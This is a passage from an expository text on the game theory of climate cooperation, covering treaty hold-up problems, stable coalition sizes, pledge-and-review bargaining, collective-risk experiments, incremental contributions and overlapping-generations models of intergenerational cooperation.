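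Governments do not always behave this way. Before the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, Europe promised to cut its emissions by 20% whatever happened, and by 30% if there was a satisfactory agreement. Some observers thought this weakened its bargaining position, while others saw it as a way to show good intentions and get real negotiations started.

### The hold-up problem

A country that has already built wind farms can reduce its emissions cheaply, so other countries ask it to make larger cuts. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one party spends money first and its partners then bargain for part of the return. In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) cites a 2008 newspaper report in which leaders seeking concessions argued that countries like Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy.

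Suppose two countries negotiate how to share 12 units of emissions, and each unit yields one unit of energy. One has 6 units of clean energy and the other has 2. In Harstad's model they agree to use equal amounts of energy, 10 units each, so the cleaner country gets 4 units of emissions and the dirtier one gets 8. If the cleaner country had built 2 more units of clean energy, each country would use 11 units, and the cleaner country's share of emissions would fall to 3. It would have paid for 2 more units of energy but could use only 1 more. With ten countries, it could use only a fifth of a unit more.

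Countries that expect this invest less, and the result can be worse than no agreement. In a three-country example based on Harstad's model, each country wants 10 units of energy. Falling short by d units costs it d²/2, total emissions of G cost every country G²/2, and clean capacity costs 1 per unit.

| | Energy used by each | Clean capacity of each | Total emissions | Cost to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
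| Full cooperation | 9 | 8.9 | 0.3 | 9.4 |
| No agreement | 8 | 7.3 | 2 | 11.3 |
| Limits negotiated after investing | 7 | 6.7 | 1 | 11.7 |

The agreement halves emissions, but the countries have built so little clean capacity that they must give up a lot of energy. With these cost functions, if more than two countries take part, all of them are worse off than with no agreement. Harstad treats this result as depending on the price of clean capacity, but the price cancels out of the comparison. The countries could avoid the loss by promising never to negotiate, but nobody would believe them, because once they have invested, they all gain by signing.

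A better solution is to set long-term limits before anyone invests. A country then keeps the full benefit of any clean energy it adds. The problem returns as the treaty nears its end and a new round of bargaining approaches, so Harstad finds that treaties should last longer when investment matters more. But nobody knows what the right limits will be decades from now. In Fearon's model, states also hold out longer over terms that will last, which favours shorter treaties. Harstad's model leaves out this delay because it assumes that bargaining takes no time.

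Another option is to keep strict limits in force while the countries renegotiate them. A country that has not invested will then badly need the limits relaxed, which weakens its bargaining position. In Harstad's model, this can give countries the right incentive to invest, even though they would pledge deep cuts and relax them every time, which would look to an outsider like a series of broken promises.

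### A bad fallback that keeps countries in

In Barrett's treaty model, the largest stable agreement has three members when the countries cannot prevent the catastrophe. Larger agreements fail because a country that leaves saves the cost of its own cuts, while the remaining members cut only slightly less. Marco Battaglini and Harstad showed in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (2016) that the hold-up problem can make leaving less attractive.

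Suppose everyone expects 21 countries to sign a long treaty, and one stays away. The other 20 can sign a long treaty without it, or sign a short one and hope it joins next time. A short treaty brings back the hold-up problem, so its members invest no more in clean energy than they would without a treaty. The absent country then benefits much less from their efforts, and may decide it is better off joining.

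For this to work, a short treaty must hurt the absent country enough to bring it in, but not hurt the others so much that they would rather go on without it. Let χ be the cost of clean capacity relative to the cost of using less energy, and δ the discount factor. As Harstad sets out the result, a treaty with m members is stable if

m ≤ 3 + 2δ/(χ − δ) and m ≤ 1 + 1/(1 − √((χ + δ)/(χ + 1))).

The first condition keeps the would-be free-rider in the treaty, and it holds for any m if χ is below δ. The second makes the other countries willing to wait. With a discount factor of 0.9, the largest possible treaty has 30 members if χ is 0.5, 21 if it is 1 and only 4 if it is 2. When clean energy is expensive, countries cut emissions mainly by using less energy, so a fall in investment is a weak threat.

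If all goes as expected, the countries never sign the short treaty, which serves only as a bad alternative. The result also depends on timing. When Eichner and Kollenbach (2023), whom Harstad cites, changed the timing so that short treaties no longer caused a hold-up problem, the stable treaty was small again.

### Suspending the talks

According to *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model* (Kováč and Schmidt, 2019), the threat of delay can work even without any investment. In the model's simplest version, each country either cuts its emissions or does not. A cut costs the country c a year and brings every country a benefit of b. A group of k countries gains by cutting together if bk ≥ c. In each period, the countries can either sign a permanent treaty, which ends the talks, or suspend the talks and try again in the next period with the same expected members.

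If there is only one chance to negotiate, a treaty is stable only when it has just enough members to be worthwhile. With b = 1 and c = 4, that means four members. In a larger treaty, any member could leave and the rest would still go ahead.

Now let the countries try again, with a discount factor of 0.8, and suppose everyone expects eight members. If one stays out, the other seven can sign at once and gain 7 − 4 = 3 a year, worth 15 in total. Or they can wait a year for the eighth and then gain 4 a year, worth 16 today. They wait, so the absent country gets nothing that year to free-ride on and has no reason to stay out. In general, a treaty with k members is stable if

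c/b ≤ k < c/b + 1/(1 − δ),

which here allows anything from four to eight. More patient countries can sustain larger treaties.

In Fearon's model, patience prolongs the dispute because a state that holds out can win better terms. In Kováč and Schmidt's model, a country that stays out cannot improve its terms, since the treaty is the same for every member, and its absence stops the others from signing. The option to wait therefore helps when the parties are waiting for more members, signing now would rule out a better treaty later, they expect the missing country to return soon, and they lose little by waiting. The model leaves out investment, so countries can't use the extra year to worsen one another's positions as Beccherle and Tirole describe.

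Expectations matter as well. If everyone expects only four members, four will sign, and if nobody expects a treaty there may be none.

In a second version of the model, chance decides who the members will be in each new round. A country asked to join today might be a free-rider tomorrow, so it signs only if today's treaty is good enough to make up for losing that chance. Kováč and Schmidt consider a case where a free-rider gains twice as much as a member. The treaty must then include at least a share 2 − 1/δ of all countries, where δ is the discount factor, provided δ is high enough that this share amounts to more than three countries, the number that join in the one-shot game. With 20 countries and a discount factor of 0.8, the treaty needs at least 15 members.

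### Between certain success and certain failure

Kováč and Schmidt assume that a signed treaty is permanent. In *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, Karp and Sakamoto (2018) let countries abandon any agreement after one period, as Canada did when it left the Kyoto Protocol. A new round of talks then produces either a small agreement or a large one, with randomly chosen members. Patient countries abandon small agreements at the first opportunity but keep a large one.

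How countries behave now depends on how likely they think a large agreement is in the future. A country in a large agreement will want to break it up if it is sure that new talks would quickly produce another, because next time it might be one of the free-riders. Countries that think a large agreement is nearly impossible will settle for a mediocre one and keep it. Karp and Sakamoto call the belief between these extremes "sober optimism".

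In an example with 15 countries and a discount factor of 0.7, a seven-member agreement can last only if each round of talks has between a 10.7% and an 11.3% chance of producing an agreement. Above that range, members would leave, and below it, six countries would settle for a six-member agreement. At 11%, reaching an agreement takes about nine rounds on average. A five-member agreement can last if the chance is no higher than 3.2%. An agreement among all 15 countries becomes possible when the discount factor exceeds 0.861.

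Governments probably could not share a belief as precise as 10.7% to 11.3%, and Karp and Sakamoto also regard agreements that need such a narrow range as less plausible. The range is wider when countries are more patient. The model fits some of the history of climate talks, in which a conference at The Hague failed in 2000 and the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol before the Paris Agreement was reached in 2015. But a theory in which failures can precede success at random would fit many histories, and nobody has measured what the negotiators believed.

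### Pledges that others might refuse

Under the Paris Agreement, each country announces its own emission cut and makes a new pledge every five years. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad, 2018) models this as a game in which all parties propose their own contributions at once. If any party rejects the set of pledges, all of them propose again after a delay. Something like this happened at Copenhagen, where objections from a few countries, led by Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela, kept the conference from adopting the accord.

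If every country knew exactly how patient the others were, none would contribute more than it would in its own interest anyway. If one country pledged slightly less than the others expected, they would accept, because a small loss is better than a delay. Every country could reduce any positive pledge this way, so none would pledge anything.

Uncertainty about the others' tolerance for delay changes the calculation. A government distracted by an election, for example, may not mind putting off the deal, so even a slightly smaller pledge carries some risk of refusal. Let each unit that a country contributes bring a benefit of α to each of the other n − 1 parties, and let contributing x cost βx²/2. Full cooperation would require

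x = (n − 1)α/β.

In Harstad's main equilibrium, each party contributes w times this amount, where w measures how likely the others are to have almost no objection to delay. The length of the delay doesn't affect the contribution, because a longer delay makes a refusal worse for the party that caused it but less likely in the same proportion.

If each party's impatience is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to twice its average, w is one half. Harstad shows that w can't exceed one half for any symmetric distribution with a single peak, if the parties are alike and their impatience varies independently. Half the ideal contribution still achieves three quarters of the gain from full cooperation, because the last units cost the most. When the parties know one another well, w is close to zero and the pledges are worth little.

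Countries also give up little by joining when pledges are this modest. Harstad offers this as a reason why nearly every country signed the Paris Agreement, while only 37 had binding targets under Kyoto. He acknowledges that Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments on pledge-and-review gave negative results.

### Bargaining under shared risk in the laboratory

In two experiments, people negotiated in situations where delay made a shared danger worse. In *Collective Risk and Distributional Equity in Climate Change Bargaining* (Mahajan, Kline and Tingley, 2021), 182 American students bargained in pairs over how to split a cost of 100. In the basic version, each player started with 100. After every refusal, the game had a 25% chance of ending without a deal. If it did, each player risked losing everything, and the probability of that loss was 20% after the first refusal and rose by 10 percentage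 points with each further one.

Waiting was more profitable at first. An equal split left each player with 50. Refusing once, then agreeing to the same split if the game continued, was worth 57.5 on average, because a player whose game ended early still had an 80% chance of keeping 100. Self-interested players should therefore have waited until at least the fourth offer to agree, but about half of the pairs had agreed by the third. Perhaps they feared the growing risk more than they needed to, or just wanted to be fair.

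In other versions, one player was safer, with a risk that began at 5% and rose by 5 points, or richer, with 150 against the other's 50. Safer players made more generous offers to their more vulnerable partners, while richer players made less generous ones. The more generous offers did not bring quicker deals. When the players had equal wealth but unequal risks, the odds of accepting the first offer were about half those in the basic version. Mahajan and colleagues call this lower success rate a puzzle. It is surprising because the vulnerable player answered the first offer and had more to fear from refusing it.

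In *Bargaining in Climate Change Negotiations*, Gosnell and Tavoni made delay costly by tightening the target as the talks went on. They put 336 people in London into groups of six. Each group had £100 in total, and each player said how much of their own money they wanted to keep. The group had a deal if these demands totalled £60 or less. This limit fell by £10 after every two rounds, and a group with no deal after eight rounds kept only £10. Of the 56 groups, 53 reached a deal, on average in the second to fourth round.

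In most groups two players were rich, with £30 each, and four were poor, with £10 each. The rich began by asking to keep about 60% of their money, rather than offering to carry more of the burden, and the poor asked to keep a little more than that. These groups took 3.1 rounds on average to agree, compared with 2.5 when everyone had the same amount.

In some groups, the poor players, the rich players or both could first make binding side deals that capped what each member could demand. Groups agreed after 2.3 rounds when only the poor could do this and after 3.5 when only the rich could, but with ten groups in each version, the difference may be due to chance. Poor players lowered their demands by about 3 percentage points for each poor player who had met the target in the previous round, though this result was only weakly significant. Rich players asked to keep about 2 points more for each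 poor player who had met it.

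## Contributions and incentives that build up over time

Parties that cannot agree on a whole plan can still begin with a small part of it. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), imagined two parties who each promise to give the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does the same. Once one has paid, the other can keep its money. Both foresee this, so neither pays. If they divide their contributions into many small payments, each can test the other's good faith and stop as soon as the other stops, so neither risks more than one small payment.

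Schelling thought the same trick would work for threats. A donor country that threatens to end all its aid if the money is misused may not be believed, because carrying out the threat would hurt both sides. A threat to make a small cut for each small misuse is easier to believe, and a few early cuts can show that the donor is serious. He also advised adversaries to keep some minor disputes open for practice, because they may struggle even to start talks when only the biggest question is left.

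Splitting a contribution into small payments does not remove the problem of a known last round. Suppose each party can pay in 100 instalments of $10,000 and values every dollar the charity receives, from either of them, at 80 cents. Each instalment then costs its giver a net $2,000 and is worth $8,000 to the other party. By backward induction, both keep their money from the first round on.

A bonus for finishing can prevent this. If a foundation promises to add something once the total reaches $2 million, and the addition is worth more than $2,000 to each party, each will pay the last instalment as long as the other does. The threat to stop paying then protects the earlier instalments as well. The payments could also shrink without ever ending. If the parties take turns and do not discount the future, each payment is worth making as long as the next one will be more than a quarter as large.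 (In practice, of course, a payment can't shrink below one cent.)

### Finishing a project and starting one

A flood wall is useless until it is finished, whereas a charity can use any amount of money. Suppose a wall costs 10 million and is worth 6 million to each of two towns. Neither town would build it alone. But once 7 million has been spent, finishing the wall costs only 3 million and is still worth 6 million to each town, so either would pay the rest if it had to. The 7 million does not affect that decision because nobody can get it back.

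Getting started may not be enough for the towns, even though each payment makes the next one more worthwhile. In *Joint Projects without Commitment* (1991), Anat Admati and Motty Perry model two partners who take turns contributing until a project is complete, without a binding contract. The game has only one equilibrium path, on which the partners may fail to complete a project that would benefit them both.

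In the flood-wall example, suppose each turn of delay makes the finished wall worth 10% less. A town that lets the other finish one turn later gets 5.4 million without paying the last bill, so it will pay that bill itself only if it is 0.6 million or less. By the same reasoning, the payment before the last can be at most 1.03 million, and the one before that 0.83 million. The payments never add up to more than 6 million, however many the towns make, and one town would have paid that much by itself. The wall costs 10 million, so neither town starts, although together they would gain 12 million from it.

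Admati and Perry found that the outcome becomes efficient in a "subscription game", where partners pay only once their pledges cover the whole cost. Each town can then pledge 5 million without risking paying for an unfinished wall.

Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews reached a more hopeful result in 2000, even without such pledges. In their model, all players can contribute in every period but see only the total so far, and a partly finished project can bring some benefit. If the players are patient, want similar things and have enough time, some equilibria bring the project close to completion. Each player keeps giving because the others would stop if the total fell behind. But as in other repeated games, the players may also settle on giving nothing.

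People do not always ignore money they have already spent. In an experiment reported in *Bygones in a public project* (Haita-Falah, 2021), people contributed in two stages. They gave more in the second stage when they could not recover what they had given in the first, especially if they had given a lot. Economists would call this a mistake, but it may help groups complete shared projects.

### When one contribution replaces another

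Progress can also discourage further contributions. Suppose five towns share an emergency grain reserve. One adds 10 tonnes, and in response each of the other four adds 2 tonnes less the next year than it otherwise would have. The reserve ends up only 2 tonnes larger than it would have been, so the first town has given 5 tonnes for each extra tonne in the reserve. Towns that expect this response give less from the start.

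Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2014), in *Dynamic Free Riding with Irreversible Investments*, showed that the total a group contributes depends greatly on whether members can take their contributions back. If they can, the group may settle at any of a range of inefficient levels, however patient its members are. An earlier version of the paper, *The Free Rider Problem*, found that this range widens in larger groups, as the highest possible level rises and the lowest falls.

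If nobody can withdraw anything and the stock hardly wears out, the range of possible levels shrinks towards a single one, the highest that was possible with withdrawals. In the grain example, the other towns have stopped adding grain by the time the reserve is near its final size. If they also can't remove any, a town that adds a tonne makes the reserve a full tonne larger. Battaglini and colleagues proved that, with irreversible contributions, the highest level the group can sustain approaches the efficient one as its members become more patient.

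The three economists tested the theory in *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* (2016). Groups that could not withdraw their contributions built up about ten times as much as groups that could, though both accumulated too slowly. This result favors building things like sea walls over paying into a fund that members can withdraw from. It also qualifies Schelling's advice, because small payments are less useful if a party can take them all back at the end.

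### Why groups give late

The students in Milinski's collective-risk game had ten rounds to reach their target, and they tended to put off contributing until the second half. In *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013) explained why extra rounds help a group and why its members still put off so much of their contribution.

In their simplest model, two players each have 1 unit of money. Together they must contribute 1 unit, or each loses whatever they have left with probability r. If there is only one round, two players who pay a fair share of ½ keep ½ each, while two who pay nothing can expect 1 − r. Paying is therefore worthwhile only if r is above ½, and even then only if the partner is likely enough to pay too. In a large population, fair sharers do better than defectors only when they make up more than

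(1 − r)/r

of the population, which is a third at a risk of 75% and a ninth at 90%. When they are rarer than that, they die out.

With two rounds, there are eight possible strategies, because a player decides whether to give ½ in the first round, and whether to give ½ in the second if the partner has already given and if the partner has not. One of them, the conditional cooperator, waits in the first round and gives in the second only if its partner gave in the first. Among defectors it never gives, so it earns as much as they do and can become common by chance. Once there are enough conditional cooperators, a player who gives early will often meet one and succeed. This lets a population escape from universal defection, which is much harder in the one-round game because fair sharers lose money while they are rare.

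When Hilbe and colleagues simulated this game, almost nobody contributed if the risk of disaster was below 50%. At intermediate risks, contributions rose in both rounds, and early givers were the largest group. At high risks, most players waited for the second round. When disaster was certain unless players contributed enough, they were twice as likely to give in the second round as in the first. Average payoffs were lowest at an intermediate risk, where the danger was already serious but many populations still failed to cooperate.

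Early contributors help to establish cooperation, but others can easily exploit them once it is established. Waiting also protects a player from having to cover other players' shortfalls. In the longer games, each round has a maximum contribution, so a player who gives nothing in the first half can contribute at most a fair share in the second.

Extra rounds also helped larger simulated groups, which otherwise had more trouble reaching the target than pairs did. Some groups still failed even with twelve rounds and an almost certain loss if they missed the target. The simulated players also delayed more than Milinski's students had. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that people might wait longer too if they played the game many times and learned from it.

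### Interest, repeated losses and uncertain deadlines

Waiting has no penalty in that model because a late contribution is as useful as an early one. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, simulated what happens when early contributions earn interest. Without interest, the most common behaviour at high risk was to give nothing in the first half of the game and the maximum in the second. With enough interest, most giving moved to the first half, and groups could reach the target while contributing less in total.

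The interest has to be high enough for a small early payment to replace a larger late one. At 10% a round, €2 paid in the first of ten rounds grows to €4.72 by the last, more than the €4 a player could add in that round. But in the simulations, interest also made cooperation less stable, because new strategies could invade more easily.

The timing of the danger also matters. In *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues, 2018), players could lose part of their wealth in any round, and the probability of a loss fell as the group's total contributions rose. This favours early action, as a two-round example shows. Suppose a player has 10 units of wealth, and each possible disaster has an 80% chance of destroying half of it. Paying 3 units reduces that chance to 20% from then on.

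| When disaster can strike | Pay in round 1 | Pay in round 2 | Never pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the end of round 2 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| At the end of one round, chosen at random | 6.3 | 4.65 | 6.0 |
| At the end of both rounds | 5.7 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

If disaster can come only at the end, the player loses nothing by waiting and may learn what others will do. In the other two cases, contributing late is worse than never contributing, because the player may suffer the loss and then contribute to protection as well. Abou Chakra and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. Waiting succeeded only when players knew when the danger would come and could largely remove it by reaching a threshold. When losses could recur, players contributed early even if a single loss would not ruin them.

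People also act sooner when they do not know the deadline. In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (2020), Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues had 41 groups of six play a version of Milinski's game with a 90% risk. Some groups knew that the game would last ten rounds. For others, the game had a one-in-three chance of ending after each round from the eighth onwards. For the rest, it had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round from the sixth onwards. The average length was ten rounds in all three versions.

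Of the 12 groups that knew the deadline, 8 reached the target, usually only in the last round. When groups did not know the deadline, the successful ones reached the target by about round 8. Acting earlier did not make success more likely, and groups facing the most uncertain deadline did somewhat worse, although this difference could be chance. A group that aimed for round 8 was safe if the game could not end sooner, but had a 36% chance of running out of time if the game could end from round 6 onwards.

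The uncertain deadline also made contributions more unequal, and fewer players gave exactly their fair share. In the groups that succeeded, players gave more after the others had given more, much as Schelling would have hoped. Uncertainty about the deadline therefore did less damage than uncertainty about the threshold in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, plausibly because players can deal with an uncertain deadline by paying the same amount sooner, while an uncertain threshold requires them to pay more.

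### When early action makes later action cheaper

Early contributions can also make later ones cheaper. In 2000, when wind and solar power cost far more than coal and gas, Germany began requiring its utilities to pay above-market prices for renewable electricity. Manufacturers expanded to meet the demand, found better methods and cut their prices. China, whose government also supported the industry, became the largest producer of solar panels. By the mid-2010s, solar power could cost less than coal and gas in many parts of the world.

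*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* (Steel, Mintz-Woo and DesRoches, 2023) describes this history and illustrates it with a "tipping game". Ten players take turns deciding whether to put $1 into a pot, which is multiplied by five and shared equally among all ten. If the price stayed at $1, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, because each contributor gets back only 50 cents of their own dollar. But each contribution reduces the price by 25 cents for everyone who contributes later, so the second contributor pays 75 cents, the third 50 cents and the fifth nothing. From the third contributor on, nobody loses by contributing, whatever the others do. Two players who are willing to take a loss, or who foresee that the rest will follow, are enough to start the process.

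If all ten contribute, the first player gains $4. But a player who could go last would gain $6.25, because by then the rebate for contributing exceeds the cost by $1.25. Everyone would therefore like someone else to go first, so the game is somewhat like chicken. Steel and colleagues accept that too many players might wait. They consider this less worrying than free-riding in a prisoner's dilemma because a few leaders can start the process and waiting has its own risks. A carmaker that is slow to switch to electric cars, for example, may lose its customers.

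The reward for leading is a cumulative incentive, so its present value depends on the discount rate. Suppose someone must spend 50 units on expensive early equipment before clean power becomes cheap, and that the world then saves 9 units a year for ever, starting next year. The savings are worth 90 at a discount rate of 10% and 450 at 2%. A country that gets a fifth of them receives 18 at the higher rate and 90 at the lower one, so it would pay the 50 by itself only at the lower rate, though the investment is good for the world at either rate.

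### Is cutting emissions a sacrifice?

Philosophers often present cutting emissions as a sacrifice that safe countries make for vulnerable ones, or that people alive today make for future generations. Steel and colleagues think this picture is out of date. They point out that both of the high-emission scenarios used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) include 4°C of warming by the end of the century within their very likely range. Many researchers fear that societies could collapse at that level of warming. By some estimates, two thirds of today's infants may live to see 2100.

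Rapid emissions cuts would also benefit people alive today. They would noticeably slow warming within about two decades and reduce air pollution from fossil fuels, which is estimated to cause between 3.6 and 8.7 million early deaths each year.

The argument from collapse has limits because Steel and colleagues do not estimate the probability of collapse, and more recent projections make the worst scenarios look less likely. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected warming of about 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, which is close to the IPCC's intermediate scenario. In that scenario, Steel and colleagues worry more about the collapse of particular societies and widespread food shortages than about worldwide collapse.

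A bigger difficulty, familiar from Barrett's treaty model, is that cutting emissions can benefit everyone now alive without giving each country a reason to act. Steel and colleagues reply that such models assume cutting emissions always costs money and that one country's cuts do not make another's cheaper.

If the cost parameter c in Barrett's example falls from 1 to 0.5, the loss needed to make a country do its part when the others do theirs falls from 420.5 to 196. But a country that ignores the catastrophe still cuts only 2 units, when 40 would be best for the group. The cost would have to fall by a factor of 30 for the countries to avoid the catastrophe without coordinating.

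Costs have continued to favour renewable power since Steel and colleagues wrote. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025), 91% of new renewable capacity completed in 2024 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative. Solar power was on average 41% cheaper. These figures leave out much of the cost of storing electricity and keeping supply reliable. Borrowing also remains expensive in many poor countries, which hurts solar and wind power especially because most of their costs come at the start.

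Making steel and flying planes without emissions are still much further from paying for themselves. The Global Carbon Project expected the world's fossil-fuel emissions to reach a record 38.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. Falling costs have made a large part of cutting emissions profitable, but they have not yet been enough to bring the total down.

### Conflict within countries

Even when a country as a whole would gain from cutting emissions, coal miners and oil companies may lose. Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that conflicts between those who lose and those who gain explain climate policy better than free-riding does. They found that governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, and whether or not a treaty was in place to deter free-riders.

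Recent American policy fits their account. Steel and colleagues cite the subsidies that Congress passed in 2022 as one reason building new renewable plants had become cheaper than running nearly all existing American coal plants. In July 2025, after party control had changed in Washington, Congress cut back many of those subsidies. Other countries' actions at the time do not easily explain either decision.

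But this kind of evidence can't rule out free-riding, because a government free-riding in a prisoner's dilemma would also ignore other countries' policies. Climate treaties don't show whether governments are free-riding either, because none has yet punished free-riders severely enough to reveal how governments would respond.

The two explanations are also compatible. Domestic conflict can explain why a government does less than its own country's interest requires and why policy changes so much from one election to the next. Free-riding can explain why even a government that acted entirely in its country's interest would do too little for the world.

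## How successive generations keep cooperation going

Governments lose elections and officials retire, so the people who start a long project rarely finish it. Many organisations nevertheless keep working for centuries, even though a member who is about to leave has no future dealings there to protect and so no self-interested reason to keep contributing. Economists study these organisations with overlapping-generations models, in which new players replace old ones a few at a time, so that old and young are always present together. In *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, Cremer (1986) argued that when an organisation has no end, its members have different incentives and cooperate more than they would in a single encounter, even though their own time in it is limited.

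### Five members of different ages

For example, a group might have five members who each belong for five periods. After every period the oldest member leaves and a newcomer joins, so there is always one member of each age. Contributing costs 1 and gives each of the five members 0.4, so a contribution is worth 2 to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor.

The group's rule is that everyone but the oldest member contributes, and if anyone breaks it, nobody contributes again. The four contributions give each member 1.6 a period. The oldest keeps all of it, and the others are left with 0.6 after subtracting the 1 they each contributed. A younger member who doesn't contribute gets 1.2 that period from the other three contributions and nothing in later periods.

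A member with one period left after this one gets 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 by complying and 1.2 by deviating. Younger members have more to lose by deviating. The totals below assume the group is certain to survive, and the last column gives the highest hazard at which complying is still at least as good as deviating.

| Periods left after this one | Total from complying | Total from deviating | Highest hazard per period |
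|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (youngest) | 4.0 | 1.2 | 51% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 52% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 62.5% |

No threat can make the oldest member contribute, but the others know this and allow for it. The prospect of a final period without having to contribute also gives the next-oldest member a reason to contribute now. If all five joined and left together, they would have the same last period, and backward induction would rule out cooperation from the start.

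Without a hazard, the youngest member gains 2.8 by complying and the next-oldest only 1.0, so the group could ask more of its newcomers. This fits Cremer's finding that giving the youngest workers the hardest tasks can be best.

A high enough risk that the group will end changes which member is most tempted to deviate, because the best payoff comes in a member's last period and the youngest must wait longest for it. Up to a risk of 37.5% per period, the next-oldest member still has the least to gain by complying. Above that, the youngest has the least to gain, and above about 51% the youngest does better by deviating. Impatience has the same effect.

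### Kandori's theorem

Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved a folk theorem for groups whose members are gradually replaced. If players live long enough and overlap for long enough, they can sustain approximately any mutually beneficial outcome.

The result is approximate because players near the end of their lives may still fail to cooperate. In the five-member group, each member would earn 5 over a lifetime under full cooperation and earns 4 under the rule. If members stayed for fifty rounds, with one leaving every ten rounds, the group would lose only each member's last contribution, and each would earn 49 out of a possible 50 over a lifetime. A long overlap gives the others time to punish and reward one another.

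With three or more players, the usual folk theorems need an extra condition, because the group has to reward the punishers without also rewarding the offender. Kandori's theorem does not need this condition, since the group can reward the punishers after the offender has gone.

Smith (1992), in *Folk theorems in overlapping generations games*, proved several stronger versions of the folk theorem. Morooka (2022), in *A New Folk Theorem in OLG Games*, uses a construction in which the other players give the oldest player the best possible payoff for a while before retirement, but withhold it from anyone who misbehaves shortly before that period begins. Morooka also shows that discounting can help. Each player gets favourable terms when young and gives them up to newcomers later. The later sacrifice counts for little when valued from the start of a long life, so every generation can do better,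 by its own valuation, than any fixed division would allow.

As in other repeated games, it is equally stable in the five-member group for nobody ever to contribute.

### A known last generation

This cooperation depends on new members always joining. Suppose everyone knows that the member who joins in period 100 will be the last. From then on the group shrinks by one each period. In period 102 it has three members, and a contribution would still bring them 1.2 in total for a cost of 1. In period 103 it has two, and a contribution would bring them only 0.8, so neither will make one. The three members in period 102 therefore have no future cooperation to lose, and they contribute nothing. The four members in period 101 foresee this and contribute nothing either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so nobody contributes even in period 1, whose members will all have left long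 before the last generation arrives.

A group with a 50% chance of ending each period can cooperate, even though it will last only one more period on average, because there is always a fair chance of a next period. But cooperation is impossible in a group that is certain to last exactly a hundred periods, at least if its members reason backward from the last one.

### Paying for the young through the old

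In the five-member group, every contribution slightly benefits the person who makes it. Rangel (2003), in *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods*, asked how selfish people could be brought to pay for things that benefit only their successors, such as schools or a clean environment. In his model, people pass through youth, middle age and old age, and the middle-aged decide how much to spend on the old and how much to invest for the young.

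If investing in the young is their only decision, the middle-aged invest nothing, because they have already received whatever their elders left them and nobody can take it back. But they will soon need support in old age, and the next generation can reserve that support for people who both looked after the old and invested in the young.

Let w be a generation's lifetime wealth, b its spending on the old and f its investment in the young. V is the value of what it consumes privately, and B the value of the support it later receives. A steady level of both kinds of spending can last if

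V(w − b − f) + B(b) ≥ V(w) + B(0).

For example, suppose supporting the old lowers a generation's payoff by 3 and receiving support in old age raises it by 5. Taking part then brings a net gain of 2, so a generation would invest up to 2 in the young to avoid losing that support. The punishment can be brief. A generation that neglects its duties receives no support in old age, but its successors are not punished for withholding it, and investment in the young continues throughout.

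Any exchange that requires cooperation between generations and leaves each of them better off will serve the same purpose as pensions. Rangel mentions honouring the national debt and keeping taxes on capital low as examples.

The condition does not depend on the benefit of the investment. In the example, people could be induced to pay 1.9 for something worth 2 to their successors, but not 2.1 for something worth 100. This is a serious limitation when the investment would prevent a catastrophe, because a greater danger to later generations does not raise the amount selfish people will pay.

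How much altruism helps depends on its form. Without the link to support in old age, people who care how much their successors inherit will still invest something, but too little. This underinvestment disappears if people value their descendants' whole welfare as their own, as the heads of families do in Growiec and Prettner's model.

Laws that guarantee support for the old can weaken the arrangement. If the law already requires support that costs 1 and is worth 2.5, a generation that neglects the young still gains 1.5, so the threat of losing any further support can induce it to invest only 0.5. If the law guarantees the ideal level of support, that threat can't induce any investment. A legal minimum for investment in the young instead raises the amount of investment that people can sustain. But the generation in power has a reason to guarantee support for the old and not to require investment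 in the young.

Rangel concludes that pensions can help the environment, because voters may invest in it if they believe that future voters will otherwise stop paying their pensions. This is one of many possible equilibria, and it is hard to think of a country that has cut pensions because the retired had neglected the environment. The link is easier to imagine within a family, where parents have a reason to be nice to the children who will pick their nursing home, an example Rangel takes from a bumper sticker.

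### What newcomers know

People can reward or punish their elders only if they know what those elders did. The "pension game", which Peter Hammond studied in 1975, shows how much they may need to know. An endless line of players each make one choice, whether to support the player before them. These are the payoffs from a later experiment:

| | Successor supports you | Successor refuses |
|---|---|---|
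| **You support your predecessor** | 50 | 15 |
| **You refuse** | 70 | 30 |

Everyone gets 50 if all support their predecessors and 30 if all refuse. If players can see every earlier choice, they can sustain support by following the rule "support as long as everyone before you has done so".

If players see only the last choice, they might try copying it. But a player whose predecessor refused would then get 30 by refusing and 50 by supporting, because the successor would copy the player's own choice. Since the player does better by supporting, the threat of refusal that protected cooperation is not credible.

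A longer memory does not solve the problem. If everyone can see the last ten choices, my successor cannot see the oldest choice that I can see. That choice will not affect how my successor treats me, so I have no reason to respond to it. Everyone therefore responds to nine choices at most, and the same reasoning rules out responding to the ninth, the eighth and all the rest. According to Rangel, Venkataraman Bhaskar proved in 1998 that nobody cooperates in this type of game when players see a limited number of predecessors and do not choose at random.

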